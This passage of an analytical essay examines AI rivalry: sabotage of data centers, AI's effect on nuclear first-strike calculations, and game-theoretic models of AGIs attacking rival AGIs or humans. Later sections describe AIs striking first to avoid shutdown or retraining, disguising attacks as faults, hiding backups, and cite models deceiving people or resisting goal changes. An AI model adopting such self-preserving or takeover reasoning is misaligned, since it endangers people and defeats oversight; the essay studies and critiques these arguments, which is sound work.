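These judgments lead to opposite advice. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want remote data centers and imperfect security, while people who prefer that the United States race should want hardened data centers and a promise to retaliate severely. Both groups could support research on inspections, which would make any agreement easier to enforce.

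### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting its data centers, strengthening its cybersecurity, and preparing infrastructure and the public to cope with disruption.

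Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. People would still need to test discoveries and build factories. There would then be no single moment when one country could dominate the other, and the more likely dangers would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen or an AI system escaping control.

If Mazarr is right about the pace, MAIM addresses the wrong problem. But his own plan is most likely to fail if he is wrong. Promises of restraint are most likely to hold when power shifts slowly, but governments then have much less reason to attack anyway. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and he hopes that resilience will absorb a sudden shock. The sharp acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026 makes such a shock harder to dismiss.

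Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also puts resilience first. The United States would protect its AI industry from attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. Its aim would be to avoid disaster whatever course the race took, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy requires no agreement with China and no judgment about exactly when a project becomes dangerous, so it avoids MAIM's two most serious problems.

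China might see a fortified American AI industry as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the fortifications were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secret, heavily protected race to end in panic. Protection against foreign attack also does little to prevent loss of control, since a well-guarded data center can still produce an AI that nobody can stop. A country that relied on such protection would need another policy to deal with that risk.

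Formal arms control might offer one, but some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think its traditional forms are ill-suited to AGI. The collection includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. This would be difficult because the same model can often serve both, which is also why it is difficult to draw a line for MAIM.

### What governments have done

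Mazarr, writing in early 2026, thought neither the United States nor China was reasoning as MAIM requires. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and they did not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

This is evidence against the claim that MAIM already deters anyone. Military hackers may well be preparing attacks in secret, but a threat deters a rival only if the rival suspects it exists. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that ideas about strategy can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

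Discussion outside government has gone further. *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe*, an opinion piece published in September 2026 by the Malaysian civil society group Aliran, criticized an American think tank for discussing an escalated response to China's AI. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after talking to Xi in November are too vague to show whether either government accepts the logic of sabotage.

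## Could AI make a nuclear first strike tempting?

MAIM reflects an older fear that a rival might destroy a country's second-strike capability. Nuclear deterrence depends on that capability, and therefore on how many weapons would survive an attack, as Schelling (1980) stressed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

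AI might undermine deterrence in two ways. The stronger side might believe it could disarm its rival and escape retaliation, or the weaker side might fear being disarmed and attack while it still could.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that became a chapter of the book, asked whether two rational governments that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The book uses these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

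| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both sides like peace best, but each would rather strike first than be struck. Let *p* be the probability that B attacks. Waiting gives A an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p*, or 1 − 1.5*p*. Attacking gives it 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 − 0.5*p*. Attacking is better when *p* is above one half. More generally, if striking first is worth *h* and being struck is worth −*h*, attacking is better when *p* is above 1 − *h*. A more effective first strike lowers this threshold. With *h* at 0.9, attacking is better whenever the chance that B attacks is above 10%.

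Now suppose each government has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness, and both know this. Schelling found that the danger doesn't multiply as each fears the other's mistake, then the other's fear of its own mistake, and so on. Since 20% is below the threshold, neither government attacks on purpose, and since both can see this, they have nothing to fear beyond the original 20% chance. If the chance were 80%, both would attack at once.

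If warning systems are unreliable, two rivals can each make the other quicker to launch. A government that acts on weaker evidence of an attack will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. If its rival seems more likely to attack, it has reason to accept weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives the rival reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both would be safer if both demanded better evidence, but neither can check how much evidence the other requires. Doubt about motives can have a similar effect. As *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* points out, a peaceful government may be unable to rule out that its rival is extremely hostile, or that the rival sees the government as extremely hostile.

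### Who would have reason to attack?

Schelling's payoffs make a successful surprise attack half as good as peace, which is generous for a nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, used a more flexible formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called the threshold the "critical risk", meaning the probability of being attacked above which striking first is the better choice. He assumed that a government that decides to strike does so before its enemy can. If peace counts as 0, the critical risk is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck. The losses below are invented.

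| Government | Loss from striking first | Loss from being struck | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two rivals with secure arsenals | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| One that can destroy most of its rival's arsenal | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Its rival, which can't do the same | 95 | 100 | 95% |

The government in the second row still prefers peace. It would attack only if it thought its chance of being attacked was at least 20%, so the danger is greatest in a crisis. It would have to value victory more than peace to attack in calm times.

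Despite the saying "use them or lose them", the weaker side has less reason to attack, because an attack would bring nearly full retaliation. It would have to be 95% sure that war was coming, though it might be that sure if it knew the stronger side had passed its own threshold for attacking. If the stronger side could disarm it with few deaths, the weaker side might lose only 60 by being struck, compared with 95 by starting a war. It would then never attack first, even if it were certain that war was coming.

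Ellsberg showed that a weapon can lower the critical risk on both sides. His example was unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to deterrence. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, which would give each side more reason to strike first. AI that mainly helped find and destroy weapons would have the same effect.

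### How good must a disarming strike be?

Suppose a country has 400 nuclear weapons and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of 400.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | Almost zero |
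| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

An attacker that destroys 99% of its targets should therefore expect about four nuclear explosions in return. Even at 99.9%, it has a one-in-three chance of suffering at least one. Missile defense could partly compensate for a less effective strike. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each weapon and could shoot down 90% of those that survived, it would have a 67% chance of escaping retaliation, the same as at 99.9% without missile defense.

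Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academics think that a war in which 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through would be so terrible that "winning" it would mean nothing. American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could matter long before it made a perfect strike possible. But in Ellsberg's terms, a strike that still leads to the loss of two cities makes sense only for a government that thinks it is likely to be attacked anyway.

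The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but a single cause could disable all the weapons or let many of them survive. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling the command system so thoroughly that nobody can order a launch, and otherwise has a 99% chance of destroying each of the 400 weapons. Its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 2% to about 51%. But if the attacker uses the same AI system to find all the weapons, and there is a 10% chance that the defender has learned to fool that system, the attacker can never be more than 90% sure of success, however accurate its missiles are.

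### Can AI find the weapons?

In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. Pimpale (2026) makes the opposite case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the necessary hardware to about a tenth of its current cost.

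Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale suggests adding satellites with lasers that can detect a submarine down to 200 meters in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would detect submarines only some of the time, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines.

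The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its boats in home waters, where it can attack the drones. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Submarines have partly lost their ability to hide before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be fatal. With ten submarines at sea and a 95% chance of destroying each, an attacker would have a 40% chance of missing at least one.

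Mobile launchers, the missile trucks that Russia and China use, are more exposed. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to searching them. Speed matters as much as accuracy, because a truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometers half an hour after it was last seen, but within only about 300 after ten minutes. A faster attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover the area.

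Decoys, tunnels, nets over the roads, and faster trucks are all cheap countermeasures. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area an attacker has to search. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites. But hiding under clouds or moving at night doesn't work against radar satellites, which can image the ground through clouds and in the dark.

### Can AI stop the survivors?

An attacker that can't find every weapon might still prevent anyone from ordering a launch. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to do this, and also the hardest to assess. American nuclear command includes more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 meters underground. Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves are old technology and aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Even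 Pimpale thinks hackers are more likely to confuse or delay a warning system than to take it over.

An attacker also can't test its malware on the real target without risking discovery, and discovery might look like the start of a war. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff stopped responding.

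*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome deterrence, treats an attack on the command system mainly as a way to gain time. If the defender couldn't respond for a few minutes or hours, the attacker wouldn't have to destroy every weapon at once. It could hunt for the remaining weapons, and missile defense could intercept any it missed. According to the essay, success through this combination is more plausible than success by any one method.

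Missile defense is weak on its own. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on decoys, which the enemy has good reason to falsify. Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release any decoys, but at any moment most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors. At that rate, 32,000 would stop only about 20 such missiles launched together. A country could also bypass missile defenses with other weapons, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

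Pimpale answers that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold cost reduction is ambitious. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two rocket companies that research, engineering and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut most of the cost of parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks it could, because the price of many components reflects testing and design more than materials.

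### How large a lead would it take?

The two sides disagree more about whether the defender would have time to respond than about any one technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a long series of moves and countermoves, as in the Cold War, and the defender's moves are often simple, such as adding more weapons. Schelling calculated that an attacker whose missiles each have a 50% chance of hitting needs about 200 of them to reduce 200 enemy missiles to 100, about 800 to reduce 400 to 100, and 2,400 to reduce 800 to 100. Pimpale's attacker could afford that many missiles if AI made them cheap enough, but only if the defender had no similar AI.

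That assumption is doubtful for China, whose AI companies trail American ones by months. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes superintelligence seriously and still answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent. China could use its own AI to protect its forces, and American doubts about success would give it time to do so. The essay is more pessimistic about smaller nuclear powers and about Russia, which has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. It predicts that their weapons would only delay their decline. Delaney lists reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, including that even an attack with tiny drones that blocked missile launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

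An intelligence explosion is the best reason to doubt this reassurance. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change the calculation, and Winter-Levy warns of "windows of vulnerability" if AI improves faster than states adapt. Both think governments would still be slow to use what AI invented. A president whose advisers said they had located every Chinese weapon would have to decide whether to believe them, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a plan nobody had tested. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection but leave the plan just as hard to test.

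### When fear is enough

A country can be vulnerable without knowing it, or feel vulnerable when it is safe. Winter-Levy points out that better software for analyzing intelligence leaves no outward sign, so a rival might not notice that its launchers had become easy to find. It would then take no precautions, which is ideal for an attacker. Satellites and interceptors, by contrast, are visible years before they work well, if they ever do, so they can make a rival feel vulnerable while it is still safe. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate. A convincing rumor of such AI might also erode that confidence.

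A frightened government has many options short of attack. It could try to sabotage the rival's AI projects or build more weapons. It could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let junior commanders give the order. Goldstein and Salib expect that some countries might build their own Dead Hand systems. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a 2019 suggestion by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States might need an automated response based on AI, because new weapons leave so little time to react. These changes to launch procedures make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that countries close to a hair-trigger alert have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

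Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the countries least confident that they could retaliate are the most likely to use AI in dangerous ways. An AI system for detecting attacks would have to learn from simulations, because there have been almost no nuclear attacks, and its operators might trust it too much. In 1983, a Soviet warning system that did not use AI reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. An officer who trusted the system more, or had less time, might have reported an attack.

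A small change in how governments respond to false alarms could greatly increase the risk of accidental nuclear war. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years on average, and 1% of them lead to a launch. The chance of an accidental nuclear war within 30 years is then about 3%. If fear of a disarming strike raised the share that lead to a launch to 10%, the chance would be about 26%, even if no country ever became able to disarm another. These numbers are invented. Horowitz cautions that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so there is little evidence either way. Some governments have also promised restraint. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

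The weaker side's fear is therefore the more plausible of the two routes to war, mainly because it could lead to an accident. A disarming strike would succeed only if AI solved several hard problems at once and the rival responded too slowly, and a leader would have to be willing to risk the country on the result. A deliberate attack by the weaker side is also hard to explain, since that side would have to be almost certain that war was coming and think that starting it would help. But doubt about whether its weapons would survive is enough to make a government take risks with them.

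A country with a lead in AI therefore has reason to reassure its rivals. Pimpale sees little hope for a treaty limiting satellites or interceptors because he thinks the leader would gain nothing from it, but Schelling's argument suggests that the leader would benefit. Schelling compares nuclear rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can do business only if both have one. He applied the same reasoning to submarines. He wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect them in case the Soviet Union found a way first, but that Americans should perhaps hope no way existed.

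## Would AI systems strike first at each other or at people?

In the arguments about data centers and nuclear weapons, governments decide whether to strike first. An AI system with its own goals might also gain by attacking first, either to remove a rival AI or to stop people from switching it off. No war between AI systems, or between AI systems and people, has happened, so both arguments rest on what a system with certain goals would have reason to do.

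### A war nobody notices

In March 2025, A. Nobody, who also wrote the essay on capitalism and extinction, posted *The Silent War: AGI-on-AGI Warfare*. The argument has five steps:

1. Whatever an AGI's goal is, a rival might get in its way, so removing the rival early is safer than waiting to see what it does.
2. The attack would be sudden and total. The attacker would first locate the rival's processors, power supply and backups, then destroy them all within seconds. It could use hacked robots, drones or manipulated people to reach copies kept offline.
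3. The attacker would make the damage look like a technical fault, and researchers would start again without suspecting anything.
4. Cooperation would not last, because a single AGI built to hunt the others would force them all to strike first.
5. The winner would then turn on people, since they could always build another rival.

The essayist A. Nobody thinks such a war is almost certain if several AGIs emerge, but admits that the argument is speculative. In the essay's original opening, A. Nobody presents the war as something AGIs would drift into by themselves. In the opening of a revised version, which was still online in March 2026, A. Nobody attributes it to "AGI hunters", which people build to destroy other AGIs. The author has since withdrawn the essay from some places and developed the series it belonged to into a book, *Driven to Extinction* (2025), published under the name Axiom.

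The revision better explains the ending, in which the last AGI switches itself off because no threats remain. A machine built only to eliminate threats might do that, but one built to run a company would have no reason to. The revision also narrows the argument, which now applies only if someone builds and releases a machine designed to eliminate threats.

Even then, the fourth step doesn't follow. A hunter would give the other AGIs a common enemy, and they could warn each other and attack it together. A. Nobody compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them, and many others rely on an ally's weapons for protection. The step is more plausible if no one can tell which AGI is the hunter, so the argument depends heavily on secrecy.

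Secrecy also makes the argument hard to test. A. Nobody suggests watching for advanced AI projects that fail for no apparent reason and for unexplained surges in computing power use. But ordinary projects fail too, and a careful enough attacker would leave no other sign.

### Can a strike have no downside?

One reader objected that physical attacks on data centers would be highly visible. The author agreed, but replied that people wouldn't know who was behind them and would take them for accidents or isolated sabotage. But a series of fires at data centers would lead to investigations and better security, even if nobody suspected an AI.

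The reader also thought that waiting for a perfect strike was poor strategy and brought up maneuver warfare, in which an army tries to act faster than its enemy can respond. The author answered that a failed attack would almost guarantee the attacker's destruction, so an AGI would risk attacking only if waiting was clearly worse. Yet in the same reply, the author also wrote that eliminating a rival has no downside and that nothing like nuclear deterrence would hold an AGI back.

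Both statements can be true only if the strike can't fail. If an AGI values its own destruction at 0, being the only AGI at 1, and coexisting with its rival at 0.5, a strike makes sense only when the chance of success is above 50%. If the two AGIs' goals hardly conflict and coexistence is worth 0.9, the chance has to be above 90%.

Success is also hard to guarantee. If a rival has 20 backups and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one independently, its chance of destroying all of them is only 36%. A. Nobody accepts that hidden copies might survive but expects the stronger AGI to suppress them over time. A surviving copy could still hit back or tell people what had happened, so hidden backups would give an AGI something like a second-strike capability.

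Whether an attacker should wait depends on its risk of being destroyed first. If it has a 60% chance of success now and a 95% chance in a year, it should wait if that risk is below 37% over the year. Its rival can make the same calculation, which creates the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. That fear can start a war, but two AGIs that expect peace have no reason to hurry, so war isn't inevitable.

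### Why people and AI might fail to make a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to people and AI. He considers AIs with roughly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. These AIs wouldn't need a state to fight, and might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, pool money in cryptocurrency, or start a civil war in a country with a weak government.

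Private information is one obstacle to a deal. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from, and developers can't reliably read an AI's plans from its internal workings. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many will see AI as a docile tool. If a war would destroy 20% of everything, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. For example, if people are certain they would win, a deal is possible only if the AI puts its chance at 25% or less.

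The second obstacle is commitment. AI may become more powerful in sudden jumps, and people can't be sure that a stronger AI will keep a promise made by a weaker one. Some concessions also leave the side that makes them weaker in every later negotiation, such as an AI accepting an off-switch or people letting an AI improve itself.

If fighting started, it might also be hard to limit. Schelling thought that enemies limit wars by keeping to boundaries that both recognize, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect, and its data centers may be in the middle of human cities.

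Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and citizenship or even a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica. Another idea is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. Goldstein also wants to make it hard for AIs to organize, but giving them a territory would make that easier. An AI that wanted more power would resist a limit on its growth, so people would have to impose one before the AI was strong enough to fight over it.

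### When attack is the dominant choice

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the conflict as a simple game. The forum post *From Conflict to Coexistence* noted in 2025 that hardly anyone else had modeled it formally. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, with help from the police and the courts if necessary. The AI expects this, so it has reason to act first.

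In the table, "attack" includes people shutting down or retraining the AI as well as violence by the AI. Each cell lists people's payoff first and the AI's second.

| Without rights | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

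A right not to be deleted might not help either. Such a right would still let people exploit the AI, but they would have to treat it better. To make the AI obey, people would have to give it more than the 1000 it expects from fighting. They would also have to keep more than 3000, or they would do better by leaving the AI alone, and it would then attack them. Attacking a passive opponent is worth 5000, so people could give the AI 1500 and keep 3500, but if it were worth only 3999, no split would meet both conditions. People would also be tempted to take the right away later.

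### How trade would change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who threatened it to get its work.

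In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

| With rights | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5000 | More than 5000 each |

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game is now a stag hunt, so a side that expects an attack should still attack. Cooperation requires less trust when trade is more valuable. Let *V* be the total value of trade to each side, and suppose the other side will either attack at once or trade indefinitely. Trading is then better if the probability that the other side will trade is above 1000/(*V* − 4000). This threshold is 10% if *V* is 14,000, 50% if *V* is 6000, and almost 100% if *V* is barely above 5000. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a costly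 signal that people intend to cooperate.

The model also leaves out discounting, which gives future gains less weight than present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic, because discounting limits the total value of trade, however many trades there are. So does any risk that trade will end. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that it was the last, the whole series is worth 3/0.001, or 3000, which is less than the 5000 from a surprise attack. The chance has to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more. Larger trades would help, but an AI that expected the next government to repeal its rights might attack before that happened.

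There is some evidence that trade prevents violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. And all of this evidence is about groups of people, who have roughly equal abilities.

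### Would AI still need people?

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She does better by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

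An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need its chips to live. If it were short of energy instead, it might not, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even without a shortage of energy, people might not earn enough to live on. An AI would pay them no more than it would lose by doing the job itself, and that could be less than the cost of their food.

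Rights could also strengthen an AI that later turned on people, since it could use its property to buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for AIs of moderate power, because people can control weaker AIs and a vastly stronger one would not need to trade. In their model, war with an AI in between is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights postpone the war until the AI is stronger. To reduce this danger, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves.

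The reply depends on war being very likely without rights. Suppose people have a 50% chance of losing a war now but would certainly lose one after rights had made the AI stronger. Suppose also that rights reduce the chance of war to 20%. If war would be certain without rights, granting them cuts people's chance of defeat from 50% to 20%. But if war would be only 30% likely without rights, granting them raises the chance of defeat from 15% to 20%. Salib and Goldstein recognize that the game without rights might not be a prisoner's dilemma. They modeled it as one partly because that version is the hardest to escape, which makes it a demanding test of their solution but may exaggerate the need for it.

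The game also assumes that the AI has goals that outlast a single task. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which language models deceived people or resisted changes to their goals. In one set of experiments, the models deceived people to achieve goals given for the task, which is weaker evidence that an AI would pursue a goal for years. An AI without lasting goals would gain little from owning property, but it would also have little reason to overthrow anyone. Companies are trying to build agents that can carry out longer plans, so this objection may weaken.

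### Fighting, dividing or merging

Even a much stronger AI should prefer some deal to war, as long as it would lose something by fighting. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of everything, it would expect about 98% from fighting, so people could keep at most 2%. They might live well on 2% of a much richer world, but a tiny mistake about the odds could prevent a deal. When war destroys 20%, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to 125% before a deal becomes impossible. When it destroys 1%, the limit is about 101%. The AI could also take the last 2% later and lose almost nothing, so people would have little reason to trust its promise not to. Goldstein excludes such cases from the bargaining model, comparing them to people stepping on anthills.

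People could try to deter an AI from attacking by making an attack more harmful to the AI itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. However, such a system might give an AI a reason to attack before people finished building it.

Two AIs of similar strength would have better alternatives to war. They could divide the resources. If one had a 60% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of everything, it would expect 48% from fighting, so an equal split would be better. They could also merge by building a successor that pursued both sets of goals and then shutting themselves down. Unlike a split, a merger would leave neither AI around to attack later. But each would have to verify the successor's goals and make sure the other had not hidden a backup of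 itself. The possibility of hidden backups, which makes a first strike risky, would also make a merger hard to trust. An AI whose only goal was to be the last AGI would accept neither arrangement.

AIs that considered joining forces against people would also have to trust each other. A post on the RNWY blog summarizes the writer Assadi's argument that if a group of AIs seized people's property, each would have to worry that the others might take its property next. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its earnings and buy paperclips, without the risks of a revolution. This gives AIs a reason to respect people's property if no AI could win alone. But if they could agree on reliable property rules among themselves, they could leave people out of them.

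## How much does one sound objection refute?

A sound objection to one argument for catastrophe does not refute the others unless they depend on the same mistaken premise. Even if AI systems had good reason to keep the peace with people, for example, companies could still neglect safety and governments could still bomb each other's data centers.

### Chains and separate routes

When an argument is a chain of steps that must all hold, one sound objection can refute it. Suppose a government will bomb a rival's data centers only if it fears a shift in power, thinks the attack would work and accepts the likely response. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of an attack is 6%. Refuting any one condition brings that chance to zero, however good the evidence for the other two. When an argument instead describes separate routes to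 the same outcome, refuting one doesn't rule out the outcome, because any other route is enough to produce it.

People often mistake a chain of steps for a collection of independent reasons. Law's *A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God?* (2017) illustrates the difference with two murder trials. In the first, Jones had a motive and no alibi, fibers from his clothes were at the scene, and he confessed to a cellmate. If the cellmate was lying, the other evidence may still convict him. In the second, the prosecution proves that the killer was human, had two legs, spoke English and wore clothes, then asserts that the killer was McLatchie. The proven steps bring the prosecution no closer to a conviction, because almost everything depends on the last one. Similarly, someone who has shown that AI is improving fast and that companies are competing hard is not most of the way to showing that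 people will die out.

Most real cases combine the two structures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions are both true or if a third is true. The five arguments from AI rivalry have this form, since each requires all of its steps to be true and describes a separate route to catastrophe.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask for a separate argument at every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption, for example, doesn't show that people would fail to recover. They also warn that blocking a necessary step makes only that pathway safer, so judging the overall risk requires checking for other pathways and for weaknesses that several pathways share.

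### What the numbers look like

Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of catastrophe is 41%. A sound objection that rules out one route lowers that chance only to 34%.

Now suppose all five routes rest on one premise that has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each route independently has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of catastrophe is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5), or 34%. The table shows how much different objections would change the total.

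| What the objection does | Five independent routes | Five routes with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 34% |
| Halves the chance of one route | 38% | 32% |
| Refutes one route | 34% | 30% |
| Halves the chance that the shared premise is true | – | 17% |
| Refutes the shared premise | – | 0% |

Casting doubt on the shared premise lowers the total probability more than completely refuting one route does. The total also depends on how the routes overlap. Five routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 50% if no two can happen together, and 10% if they always happen together.

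Experience can also count against the shared premise. Suppose the premise is that rivals can't restrain themselves, and the danger period for one route passes without a catastrophe. That outcome is more likely if the premise is false, so the chance that the premise is true falls from 50% to 44%. The chance of catastrophe by one of the other four routes is then 26%, compared with 30% if a critic had instead found a flaw that affected only the first route.

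### Rebutting and undercutting

An objection can show that a conclusion is false, or only that a particular reason for believing it is bad. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) illustrates the second with an object that looks red. If you learn that a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red. But the light is no reason to think it isn't red, since red objects also look red in red light.

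An undercutting objection returns a conclusion to the probability it had without the argument. If someone thought a catastrophe was 5% likely before hearing an argument and 20% likely afterwards, an objection that completely undercuts the argument should bring them back to 5%. To push them below 5%, a critic needs some reason to think the catastrophe won't happen.

Many of the best objections to the AI arguments are undercutting. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding shows that AI development can meet the conditions for natural selection without producing selfish machines, but not that AI will be obedient. The reader who told A. Nobody that extinction could happen but might not was also undercutting the argument. By contrast, Fearon's claim that nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race from invasion gives a reason to think that one feared outcome won't happen.

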